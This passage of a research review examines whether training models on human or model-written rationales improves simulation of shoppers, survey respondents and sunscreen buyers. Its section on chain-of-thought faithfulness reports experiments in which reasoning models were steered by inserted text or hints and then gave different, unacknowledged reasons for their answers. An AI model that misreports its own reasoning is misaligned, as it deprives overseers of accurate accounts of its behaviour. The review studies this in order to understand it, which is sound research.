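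Reasons improved the prediction of individual actions under every kind of training. Their effect was largest when the model was trained by reinforcement learning alone, where removing them halved its accuracy. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning added 4.4 points with reasons and 2.1 without, perhaps because writing different reasons produces more varied attempts for the training to choose between. Learned reasoning brought no such gain with gambles, where there was little room for improvement.

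The results for session endings are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether the version without reasons kept the persona. Wang and colleagues say they removed the persona and then "further" removed the reasons, which suggests that this version had neither. If so, the fair comparison is with the version that lacked only the persona, and removing reasons improved the prediction of endings in all four rows. If the version without reasons kept the persona, removing reasons made those predictions worse in three of the four rows. The gain in predicting individual actions holds in either case.

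Personas mainly helped Customer-R1 predict how sessions would end. Giving it the wrong shopper's persona did more harm than giving it none, reducing its accuracy to 28.94% and its F1 score for session endings to 48.41%. The model was clearly using the personas, but perhaps partly to identify individual shoppers. Wang and colleagues' OPeRA test set contains 90 sessions from 15 of the shoppers, and according to Hou and colleagues, all the other sessions were available for training. A model could therefore learn a shopper's habits in training and recognize the same persona in the test. Testing it on shoppers absent from training would show whether personas help with new customers.

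### An outside rerun

Hou and colleagues, at Peking University and Alibaba, repeated the comparison in November 2026. They still used Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, so their results don't show whether newer models benefit from rationales. They fine-tuned it on each dataset with and without rationales, then scored its predictions of the next action and let it shop on its own from the start of a session.

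| Measure | OPeRA: choices only | OPeRA: with rationales | ShopCART: choices only | ShopCART: with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next actions matched (%) | 29.38 | 33.04 | 20.83 | 15.14 |
| Purchase F1 (%) | 20.69 | 52.05 | 35.46 | 59.70 |
| Departure F1 (%) | – | – | 33.71 | 14.25 |
| Error in purchase rate when acting alone | 43.33 | 15.56 | 6.37 | 1.40 |
| Error in session length when acting alone | 4.78 | 5.13 | 2.64 | 4.27 |

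Training on rationales again helped on OPeRA, by slightly more than before. On ShopCART, it lowered accuracy by more than five points, although Lu and colleagues had found a small gain there with the same base model. Much of that loss seems to come from departures, which make up over a quarter of the actions in the ShopCART test set. The model trained on rationales recognized far fewer of them.

The reversal might arise because Lu and colleagues' models could read the earlier pages in a session, while Hou and colleagues' models could read only the current page and a record of earlier actions. A shopper's decision to leave may depend on having seen several pages of unsuitable products, and a written reason would be little help to a model that cannot see those pages.

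In both studies, rationales helped models recognize purchases. When the models in the rerun shopped alone, rationales also brought their overall purchase rate closer to that of real shoppers, but made the length of their sessions less realistic. Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a third dataset from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. Retailers might therefore prefer the model with rationales for estimating sales but not for studying how people browse.

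Hou and colleagues' own simulator, ShopMind, keeps a written account of what the shopper believes, is unsure about and intends to do. It generates four possible actions, predicts what would follow from each, and chooses one with the help of a second model trained on real behavior. It matched 41.22% of actions on OPeRA and 31.29% on ShopCART, more than any other method in the comparison. Removing the written account reduced its accuracy on Taobao from 53.58% to 13.27%.

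That is the largest loss in any of these experiments, but it is not directly comparable to the others. ShopMind runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger and newer model than Qwen2.5-7B. ShopMind also uses the written account when it predicts the consequences of each action and selects one, so removing the account removes part of that process as well as the explanation.

### Reasons that predict and reasons people had

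Lu and colleagues write that a model's reasoning can aim either to make predictions more accurate or to describe how people actually think. They pursued only the first aim, as did Shop-R1. That is enough to forecast the next click, but a company that interviews simulated customers about why they left needs reasoning that describes how people think. For that purpose, Lu and colleagues suggest training on recordings of people thinking aloud.

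A description of a shopper's thoughts can make click predictions better or worse, depending on the model that writes it. Hou and colleagues had a model predict which product a Taobao shopper would click, and measured how often it ranked the clicked product above another one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 64.4% of the time when given only the shopper's past behavior. This fell to 60.8% when Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning added a description of the shopper's beliefs and intentions, but rose to 71.6% when a copy fine-tuned on ShopMind's simulated sessions wrote the description. No shopper confirmed either set of descriptions, so the fine-tuned model's descriptions may not have been more accurate about shoppers' thoughts, even though they improved the predictions.

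PiSAR, a benchmark from May 2026, comes closer to the second aim because it scores how similar a model's reason is to a recorded one. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (Bissa, Vyas and Jain, 2026) builds it from OPeRA and public app-store reviews. A model sees a screen, a description of a person and that person's intention, and writes what the person is thinking. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the model's text and the recorded text, so it doesn't measure whether the model would predict the person's action.

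| Model | Similarity to the recorded reason |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.783 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 0.482 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 0.459 |
| Gemma 4 26B, fine-tuned on the same data | 0.441 |

In one OPeRA example, the shopper was changing a search to find a wedge pillow for sleep apnea. The fine-tuned Qwen model wrote almost exactly that, while Gemma wrote, "That's exactly what I need, saves me the typing."

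The Qwen score may overstate how well the model understands shoppers. PiSAR has 5,648 records from OPeRA, which contains only 604 human reasons, so most of those records must reuse a reason or include one that the shopper did not write. Bissa and colleagues also split the data by screen rather than by person, so a shopper's favorite phrases could appear in both training and testing. They say that one Qwen answer probably came from phrases in the training data.

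Bissa and colleagues suggest that Gemma responded poorly to the training because its developers had already trained it to reason through drafts before answering. In 4% of the tests, it wrote headings and drafts until it ran out of space. One of these outputs was 5,425 characters long, while the recorded reason was "check cart". They think more data or a stronger fine-tuning method might prevent this, but they didn't test either.

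A simpler possible explanation is that Gemma's weights received roughly an eighth as many updates as Qwen's. The paper describes the two models' training settings as identical, but its table shows that Gemma's batches were eight times as large, and both models went through the data three times. The paper also gives no score for either model before fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell how much each one learned.

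None of the six models Lu and colleagues fine-tuned was a reasoning model, so an ingrained habit of drafting wouldn't explain their results either. Rationales helped the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 but hurt the 3B version. Model size doesn't easily explain that pattern, and repeating each training run a few times would show how much of it is chance.

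## Judging new products: people's own reasons against reasons written by a model

The shopping studies left open whether people's own reasons are more useful than the ones a model writes for them. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, a July 2026 study of sunscreen, Pandey and Jajoo compared the two. They tested whether a person's reasons help a simple formula predict how she rated a product, and whether reasons simulated by a language model help as much. They did not fine-tune a language model on either kind of reason.

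### Turning reasons into numbers

The respondents were 94 English-speaking Indian women aged 22 to 40 who had recently bought sunscreen. Each read about three proposed products in random order. SunVeda used Ayurvedic plant ingredients and cost 499 rupees, Dr. Anita came from a dermatologist and cost 699, and Hae was a Korean luxury product at 1,299. The women rated how likely they were to buy each one, from 1 (definitely would not) to 5 (definitely would), and then wrote why. This gave Pandey and Jajoo 282 ratings with reasons.

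GPT-5.4-mini coded the reasons without seeing the ratings, and GPT-5.5 recoded the cases where mistakes seemed most likely. The code covers seven topics: price, trust in the evidence, natural ingredients, luxury or Korean appeal, suitability for Indian skin and climate, feel in daily use, and safety. A topic gets +1 if the woman gave it as a reason to buy, −1 if she gave it as a reason not to, and 0 if she didn't use it. For example, a woman who wrote only that Hae was too expensive for everyday use would get −1 for price and 0 for luxury or Korean appeal, even if the product description emphasized that appeal.

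The formula is a ridge regression, which adds up weighted pieces of information while keeping the weights small, so that a few unusual respondents don't distort it. In simplified form,

predicted rating = b + Σ_i w_i f_i + Σ_j v_j z_j,

where the f_i are facts about the woman and the product, the z_j are the codes for her reasons, and b and the weights w_i and v_j come from fitting the formula to real ratings. Pandey and Jajoo fitted it to four-fifths of the women and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until they had tested it on everyone.

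When the formula used only each woman's background, personality and sunscreen habits, its predictions were off by 0.863 points on average. Adding her reasons reduced the error to 0.625. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.17 to 0.30, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck, even in a group this small.

### Replacing the reasons

Pandey and Jajoo then kept the formula that had been fitted with reasons and swapped in different ones.

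| Reasons given to the formula | Average error, all 282 ratings | Average error, 30 difficult ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's own | 0.625 | 1.278 |
| None (all codes set to 0) | 0.918 | 1.760 |
| Shuffled among women and products | 1.001 | 1.853 |
| Simulated survey answers | 1.140 | – |
| Simulated skeptics, enthusiasts and people in between | 1.013 | – |
| Codes predicted directly by a model | – | 2.276 |

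Setting every code to zero treats each woman as if she had given no reason. The error is then slightly worse than the earlier 0.863 because this formula was fitted to use reasons. Shuffling the reasons keeps each one as common as before but attaches it to the wrong case.

For the simulated survey answers, Google's Gemma 4 31B played an invented woman close in age to the real one and from a city of similar size, after reading a summary of the sunscreen habits of women like her. For the next row, Gemma answered as a skeptic, an enthusiast and someone in between, and its prompt included the real woman's comments on the other two products. The researchers coded all these answers the same way as the human ones. For the last row, a model from the GPT-5 family read the facts about the woman and the product and filled in the codes itself.

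None of the simulated reasons did better than using no reasons. They also did worse than reasons taken at random from the real women's answers, even though many of those were about a different product.

The last row shows the worst result, but it covers only 30 ratings, which Pandey and Jajoo chose because they were difficult. Even the women's own reasons produced twice the usual error on these ratings. Still, the simulated reasons' error of 2.276 is very large for a five-point scale, because always guessing 3 would never be off by more than 2. The simulated reasons must often have pushed the prediction toward the wrong end of the scale.

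For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin well enough, so her codes were −1 for trust in the evidence and −1 for natural ingredients. A model that reads the same product description may give +1 for natural ingredients and +1 for suitability for Indian skin, because the description presents both as advantages. If the formula started at 3 and each reason moved the rating by half a point, her own reasons would give a rating of 2 and the model's would give 4.

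Pandey and Jajoo call this echoing the concept, and their other figures are consistent with this. In the 30 difficult cases, the model recovered 91% of the women's reasons for buying but only 38% of their reasons against. Judging by its codes, it also gave roughly three times as many reasons as the women did, although the prompt specified at most two for most cases.

Other comparisons have found similar differences. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), people and language models answered a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The models' answers mentioned a median of four themes, while people's mentioned one. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that models' reasons for preferring a design differed from people's even when they preferred the same one. People often wrote about their feelings and complained about unfamiliar words,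 while the models accepted those words without question.

Gemma's three characters did better when the researchers turned their answers directly into a rating, but the average error of 0.867 only matches that of the formula without reasons. Pandey and Jajoo point out that picking the best character for each rating would cut the error to 0.485, which they take as a sign that some of the answers are useful. But picking the best character requires knowing the real rating. Three characters who always answered 2, 3 and 4 respectively would also do well by that standard, since one of them would always be within a point.

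### What the women's reasons gave away

The women had an advantage over the models because they wrote their reasons after rating the product. Someone who has just given a sunscreen 1 out of 5 will explain what is wrong with it, so her reasons partly reveal her rating.

A later check suggests that the formula's predictions improved mostly because they took into account whether each woman liked the product. When Pandey and Jajoo replaced the seven topics with a count of the positive and negative points in each woman's answer, the error was 0.593, slightly lower than with the topics. Her particular reasons therefore seem to have added little. They might still matter to a company deciding whether to cut the price or change the texture, but the study did not test whether either change would change anyone's opinion of the product.

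The models had to guess the reasons without knowing the rating, which may be impossible to do well. Conventional prediction models trained on the real codes predicted most topics only modestly well from the same facts.

This also limits what we can learn from the study about fine-tuning. The models that wrote rationales for the survey and shopping experiments knew what each person had chosen, so they would rarely have praised a product that the person rejected. Pandey and Jajoo's simulated reasons are closer to those a reason-first model has to write when predicting a new person's choice. The failure of these simulated reasons suggests that step can go wrong, but it doesn't show that synthetic rationales make poor training data.

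A fairer test would show a model each woman's rating of one sunscreen and ask it to explain that rating. Researchers could then check whether the model's explanation or her own better predicts her rating of another product.

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tested whose reasoning helps in a different setting, AI research. They asked models to approach a research problem as a particular researcher would, and another model rated from 1 to 5 how similar the results were to what that researcher had written in a paper. Llama 3.1 scored 3.13 after reading the researcher's own earlier reasoning, 2.94 after reading other people's, and 3.22 after reading neither. Qwen 3 showed the same pattern. On this measure, models did better with the researcher's own reasoning than with other people's, but no better than without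 any. The earlier papers were on different topics, which makes this a hard test of transfer.

### Do people know why they chose?

Using people's reasons may seem misguided if people don't know why they choose. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case that they often don't. In one experiment, 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

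Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked to explain a choice judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, using ideas they share with everyone around them, rather than remembering how they made it. If so, an outsider should be able to guess their explanations.

They describe an experiment that tested this. Women read a job applicant's file, which varied in five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women judged her on four qualities and estimated how much each detail had affected their judgments. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgments. The table gives the correlations of the women's estimates and the other people's guesses with the details' actual effects.

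| Judgment | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where everyone knows what should count, but had little idea about the other three cases. The outsiders gave much the same answers in all four.

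However, these correlations compare group averages for only five details. Each woman read one version of the file, so the experiment could not measure what had influenced her or whether she knew it. Other psychologists soon criticized the statistics, and a reanalysis of the same experiment found evidence of self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also wrote that their studies did not rule out that people could sometimes be accurate.

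Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured individuals instead. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two movies that differed in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. They worked out from these choices how much weight each person gave each feature, then compared that with the weights the person reported.

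The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in a repeat and 0.57 for movies. For homes, 147 decision scientists had expected about 0.44. Observers who saw all of someone's choices, and earned more for accurate answers, reached only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies. The people who chose evidently knew something that their choices didn't reveal, although accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

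The conditions favored accurate self-reports, since the features were listed in a table and the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they chose. About half the people choosing homes used a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlation in the first study was still 0.75 without them. Participants also reported their weights on scales. They had first described their choices in their own words, which is closer to the rationales used for training, but Morris and colleagues did not analyze those descriptions.

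The two sets of results are largely compatible. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate about what influenced them when the influence was noticeable and plausible, such as the size of a home, and wrong about influences such as position on a table. They did not expect people to do better than informed observers, but the newer evidence suggests that people do. The sunscreen buyers were probably fairly reliable about the influence of price or texture, which they had just read about. If the order of the products affected them, they were unlikely to mention it.

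### How a wrong reason can still help

A reason can help predict a choice without having caused it. In the notation used for reason-first models, r is useful whenever p(a | x, r) differs from p(a | x), even if r had no effect on a.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments shows why. Students memorized pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorizing such pairs raised the chance of the expected answer, here Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students almost never mentioned the memorized words when explaining their answers. They gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide", which may have had nothing to do with why Tide came to mind. But if such a reason is true, it is some evidence of what that student is likely to buy.

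Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have a "great storehouse of private knowledge" about their past, their feelings and their plans. In their example, someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have picked a standard explanation and checked that his six worst enemies weren't present. An observer could have given the same explanation but could not have made that check.

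This suggests that human rationales should be more useful than synthetic ones when they add a private fact, such as a bad reaction to an earlier sunscreen. If a person's explanation comes from ideas that everyone shares, a language model can probably write it just as well. DiSorbo and colleagues' participants were explaining decisions about imaginary strangers and shops, so they had fewer private facts to add than someone explaining a purchase.

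A false reason does more harm when someone acts on it than when it is only used for prediction. Suppose a woman turned down Hae, a sunscreen priced at 1,299 rupees, because she saw it last and was tired of reading, but wrote that it cost too much. If she does think that is a lot for sunscreen, her answer will help predict how she judges the next expensive one, but lowering Hae's price wouldn't have changed her mind.

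### Does a model's reasoning produce its answer?

A simulated shopper's reasoning can be wrong about the person, as it often was with sunscreen. It can also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. These problems are separate, because the model's answer may follow from its stated reason even if no shopper had that reason.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether traces affect answers by inserting text into them. They asked three open reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Normally, more than 99% of the lists included the expected item, in this example Albert Einstein. The researchers then started the model's trace with a sentence saying it should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and let the model continue. In another version, the reason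 given was hatred of humans. They used 50 such questions and sampled each one 100 times per model and condition, for a total of 45,000 answers.

| Model | Expected item listed: mild reason | Expected item listed: extreme reason | Admitted the reason: mild | Admitted the reason: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
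| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, but it is less clear that the reasons did, because each insertion also stated the decision to leave the item out. Inserting only the decision ("I should avoid Einstein") or only the reason (the complaint about pseudoscience) would separate their effects. Zhu and colleagues' swapped traces for gambles had a similar weakness, since some included a predicted percentage.

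The last two columns show how often the models gave the inserted reason when asked why the item was missing. They usually gave a different reason, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields, much as people in the stocking experiment must have come up with reasons when asked about identical stockings. The larger Qwen model, however, gave the mild reason most of the time. Hao and colleagues counted an answer only if it restated the reason and presented it as the model's own, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

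*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly against treating traces as explanations. By its account, a faithful trace must include everything important that led to the answer, and changing its steps should change the answer. Much of the paper's evidence comes from earlier experiments in which traces failed one of these conditions. When researchers slipped an answer into the prompt, for example, models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by combining a rough estimate with memorized sums, but when asked how it had done this, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

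Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful in other respects, since any short account of a complicated process is incomplete. When they let models generate more text, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint could affect the answer through the trace without being mentioned in it. They don't claim that all traces are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that tests with hints can overstate the problem.

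Barez and colleagues also discuss the view that traces are more trustworthy on hard problems, where a model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps. If that view is right, traces from simulated consumers would be less trustworthy. A model can guess a sunscreen rating without any reasoning, so what it writes before guessing may have little to do with its guess.

Models may be able to learn to describe their choices better. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) ran an experiment much like the one with homes and movies, but with models, first training them to give particular weights to the features of the options they chose between. The models could report those weights accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate, including for decisions they had not been trained to make. As with people, the reports were numerical weights, which are easier to check than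 a sentence about why someone wouldn't buy a sunscreen.

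## What the cases share and where they differ

A reason can help predict a choice even if it had no effect on that choice, so the way to test whether rationales improve the training data is to train models with and without them. DiSorbo and colleagues did this for rule exceptions, Kolluri and colleagues for survey experiments, and Lu and colleagues for online shopping. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on gambles, but nobody supplied the reasons, and the model learned to write its own by reinforcement learning.

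| Task | Base model | Who wrote the reasons | Order | Training examples | Measure | Choices only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule exceptions | GPT-4o | Participants | Answer first | Per scenario, 303 choices or 50 with reasons | Gap in refusal rates, in points (lower is better) | 29.3 | 15.9 |
| Rule exceptions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Participants | Answer first | 303 per scenario | Gap in refusal rates, in points (lower is better) | 16.2 | 21.9 |
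| Surveys, new studies | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini | Reason first | Answers from 170 studies | Distribution distance (lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Surveys, new studies | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o-mini | Reason first | Answers from 170 studies | Distribution distance (lower is better) | 0.151 | 0.164 |
| Surveys, new conditions | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini | Reason first | Answers from 75% of conditions | Distribution distance (lower is better) | 0.077 | 0.063 |
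| Surveys, new questions | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini | Reason first | Answers to 75% of questions | Distribution distance (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| Shopping, ShopCART | Six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters (average) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reason first | Up to about 230,000 actions | Actions matched (higher is better) | 11.8% | 14.1% |
| Shopping, OPeRA | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about 4% by shoppers | Reason first | About 5,000 actions | Actions matched (higher is better) | 32.0% | 35.1% |
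| Gambles | Qwen2.5-7B | The model itself | Reason first | 13,102 problems | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.0144 | 0.0148 |
| Gambles | Gemma 2B | The model itself | Reason first | 13,102 problems | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.0162 | 0.0526 |

In relative terms, reasons cut the error by 46% for GPT-4o and by 9% to 18% in familiar surveys, but raised it by 35% for Gemini and by 8% to 9% in new surveys. Hou and colleagues' rerun of the shopping experiments also had mixed results, with a gain on OPeRA and a loss on ShopCART.

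Some of these differences may be due to chance. Kolluri and colleagues trained each model only once. Lu and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models significantly outperformed prompted ones, but they don't report a significance test for the effect of adding rationales. Gemini's worse result after training on explanations at least wasn't confined to one or two situations. Its refusal rates differed significantly from people's in 32 of the 60 versions, compared with 20 after training on labels.

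### What might explain the conflict

The largest gain in the table came from participants' own words, but it is unclear whether human authorship was the reason. Gemini got worse when trained on the same participants' words, and rationales written almost entirely by Claude helped on OPeRA. No experiment in the table compares human and synthetic rationales for the same choices.

Synthetic rationales may also vary in quality from one person to the next. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that a model wrote much better rationales when it was given the correct label, because it only had to explain the answer, not find it. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) found that rationales written with and without the label were very similar in meaning (about 0.92 on a scale to 1), but it compared only cases where the model had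 predicted the label correctly without being given it.

These results suggest that showing the writing model the choice matters most when it would otherwise have predicted that choice wrongly. With human choices, this happens with people such as a very conservative respondent who loves an electric Hyundai. The model then has to invent a reason from a profile that suggests the opposite choice. A fine-tuned model has the most to learn from such people, but the synthetic rationales written for them are probably the least reliable.

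The order of answer and reason doesn't account for the differences in results either. The two answer-first experiments used the same scenarios but got opposite results, and the reason-first experiments also disagree with one another. Order made a large difference in Wadhwa and colleagues' tests on common-sense questions, so it may well matter here, but no experiment in the table varied only the order.

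DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that a larger number of plain labels can make up for the lack of explanations. That fits Gemini's results, but GPT-4o was also trained on 303 labels per scenario and did badly. In the survey experiments, results leveled off once the training data included about 10% of each study's participants, so adding participants would probably not have changed which method did better.

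How well the choice-only training worked may matter more than how many choices it used. The copies of GPT-4o trained on labels had not learned their training data. Among the shopping models, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the least from actions alone and gained the most from rationales.

An older experiment on moral judgments has the same weakness. Kabir, Sultan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Labels*, had 12 annotators write reasons why each of 5,000 everyday statements was ethical or unethical. They fine-tuned two models on 4,500 of these, using either the label alone or the label followed by the reason, and tested them on the other 500. Training on the reasons as well raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 62.8% to 89.4% and Mistral 7B's from 47.4% to 82.2%.

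Those gains are very large, but they start from a very low baseline. About 58% of the statements were ethical, so a model that always answered "ethical" would probably have beaten the label-trained Mistral. BERT, a much smaller and older model, reached 78.6% after training on labels. The researchers also picked the prompt and temperature that worked best for the reason-trained models and used them for all the models. Some of the benefit is probably real, since Llama 2 trained on reasons still beat BERT by 11 points. It also beat the label-trained Llama 2 at recognizing hate speech, a task neither was trained on (78.8% against 54.1%).

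Poor choice-only training can't fully explain why rationales help. In the surveys, rationales helped most on new conditions, where the choice-only model was already at its best. Among Lu and colleagues' six models, those that did worst without rationales tended to gain the most. This isn't good evidence for the explanation, because the models' accuracy with rationales has almost no correlation (0.01) with their accuracy without them, which would produce the same pattern whatever the cause.

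The base model's habits may also explain the difference. In the 2026 version of their paper, DiSorbo and colleagues tested several models from each developer without fine-tuning. OpenAI's models were significantly stricter than people in all 60 versions of the scenarios and Google's in 48, and the researchers link Gemini's success with labels to the greater flexibility of Google's models. However, the two models they fine-tuned started only about five points apart and ended 13 points apart after training on labels. Gemini's initial flexibility might explain why labels were enough for it, but not why explanations were worse.

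Model size matters less than one might expect. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter survey models lost about the same amount, and the shopping results showed no consistent trend with size. The exception is reinforcement learning on gambles, where the 2-billion-parameter model had to produce useful reasoning without examples and mostly failed.

Distance from the training data is the best-supported explanation for the differences, because it reversed the result within one study. Kolluri and colleagues kept the base model, the model that wrote the rationales, the order and the measure the same, and rationales helped Llama with new parts of familiar studies but not with new studies. GPT-4o's gain on the scenarios it had trained on fits this pattern, and so does OPeRA, where the test shoppers also appear in the training data. Gemini again does not fit, because it did worse with explanations on familiar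 scenarios.

Whether rationales appear to help can also depend on the measure. In familiar surveys, they improved the distribution of answers but lowered individual accuracy. In the shopping experiment, all six models predicted purchases better with rationales, with the average F1 score rising from 14.8% to 28.2%, but overall accuracy rose in only four. The choice of measure doesn't explain the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini, though, since DiSorbo and colleagues scored both the same way. With eight possible explanations for ten rows, several of which share a dataset, a pattern could easily arise by chance.

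### How a reason could help

Training on a reason can help the model learn what mattered in the choice. Suppose the target is "Yes. It's only a penny more." To predict the word "penny", the model has to represent how far the price exceeds the limit. Once training has strengthened that representation, the model can also use it to predict the yes or no, even though the answer comes before the reason. The model could learn the same thing from labels alone, but only by comparing many answers at different prices.

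Wadhwa and colleagues' shuffled rationales fit this account, because shuffling kept the relevant words but destroyed the argument. If the account is right, reasons should help most when a situation contains many irrelevant details, so they should help more with a web page full of products than with a short survey question.

In a reason-first model, the reason can also help the model reach the answer. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested this on 18 tasks with correct answers, from arithmetic to deciding whether a review is positive. (The first author is not the Zhu who studied gambles.) For each task, GPT-3.5 wrote rationales for 20,000 examples, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B either on these rationales followed by the answers or on the answers alone.

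Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four arithmetic tasks, and they helped with science questions too. But they lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. The gain was larger where the answer-only model did badly, and the researchers fitted a line to this relationship:

gain in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy without rationales.

(The paper prints a plus sign before 0.803, but only a minus fits its results.) According to this line, rationales help when the answer-only model is right less than about 84% of the time. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because a model already right 95% of the time can gain at most five points.

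The rule fails for human choices. Qwen2.5-7B matched 16.67% of shoppers' actions without rationales, and the rule predicts that adding them would raise this by 54 points, but the actual gain was 0.6 points. Reasoning can help with arithmetic because the difficulty lies in working through several steps, and the question contains everything needed to do so. A click is hard to predict mainly because the page doesn't show what the shopper has in mind, which further reasoning can't supply.

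Even on tasks with correct answers, each step of a rationale may not bring the model closer to the answer. Zhu, Xu and colleagues cut a rationale off at different points and had the model answer 100 times from each one. The probability of the right answer mostly fluctuated and then jumped at a single point, rather than rising steadily as they had expected.

Reasons also give the model more text to learn from. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, while each word of an explanation usually carries several. Most of that information is about how people write, not what they choose, but learning it may keep the model from becoming overconfident.

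Zhu, Xu and colleagues examined this by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. The model answered each question ten times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 60 of them right, its calibration error is 0.30.

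Rationales reduced this error in 12 of the 18 tasks. In the five tasks where they helped most, the average error fell from 0.51 to 0.06. The researchers suggest that when the target is only a short answer, training keeps raising the model's confidence after it has learned to answer correctly. This would happen less with a longer target that includes a rationale.

The improvements in calibration and accuracy were almost perfectly correlated (0.97), partly because of how calibration error is calculated. If a model gives the same answer in all ten attempts, its calibration error is the share of questions it gets wrong.

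Lower confidence could help a simulator, because overconfident models give answers that vary too little. This might partly explain why rationales improved the distributions in familiar surveys. The connection is only an analogy, however, because calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, and a survey question about taste has no right answer.

### How a reason could hurt

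Training on reasons can draw the model away from the choice. In DiSorbo and colleagues' targets, the yes or no is about one word in 18, so if every word counts equally, most of the training goes into imitating the explanation. A developer could reduce the weight of the explanation:

loss = −log p(a | x) − λ log p(r | x, a).

Setting λ to 0 gives choice-only training, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary answer-first training. The table has no reported results for values in between. Testing them would be especially useful for Gemini, where adding explanations to the same 303 choices made the fit worse.

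The harm from training on rationales also depends on other training settings. When Zhu, Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, the harm on one paraphrasing task fell from 9.2 points to 4.7. A single comparison at fixed settings can therefore overstate the harm.

The same researchers also tested whether any extra text would lower accuracy. On three tasks, they replaced each rationale with a string of meaningless tokens about as long as the average rationale. Accuracy returned to roughly the answer-only level, so they conclude that the content of the rationales had lowered it. The result rules out the longer format and the extra computation as causes. But the rationales may still have competed with the answers during training, because a model quickly learns to predict meaningless tokens, after which they hardly affect its weights.

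Synthetic rationales also carry over the assumptions of the model that wrote them, which can be difficult to spot by reading rationales individually. GPT-4o checked 360 of the rationales in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* and judged all but one helpful, and a human reviewer judged that one helpful too. The rationales still did harm when Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead of GPT-3.5.

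The problem is likely to be worse with human choices. Claude was instructed to assume that shoppers leave because they haven't found what they want, and GPT-4o-mini had to explain opinions from little more than a demographic profile. Discarding rationales that lead to the wrong answer, as Zhu, Xu and colleagues did, would be a poor remedy. In survey data, it would remove many of the respondents whose answers the model writing the rationales couldn't predict, and make each group look more uniform than it is.

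A model that reasons before answering can also get the answer wrong because its reasoning is wrong. The researchers read 100 cases in which the model trained with rationales was wrong and the answer-only model was right. The reasoning made no sense in 57 cases, merely restated the question in 23, and was sensible but missed the point in 18. One rationale that missed the point classified a story about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference as business news, when the correct category was science and technology. The answer contradicted the reasoning in only two cases.

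Even sensible reasons can distort a simulated choice if the model writes them in the wrong proportions. The clerk model that accepted 59% of late coats would accept 77% if it wrote "it is only a day" 80% of the time instead of 60%. An answer-first model avoids this problem.

### What training on answers can erase

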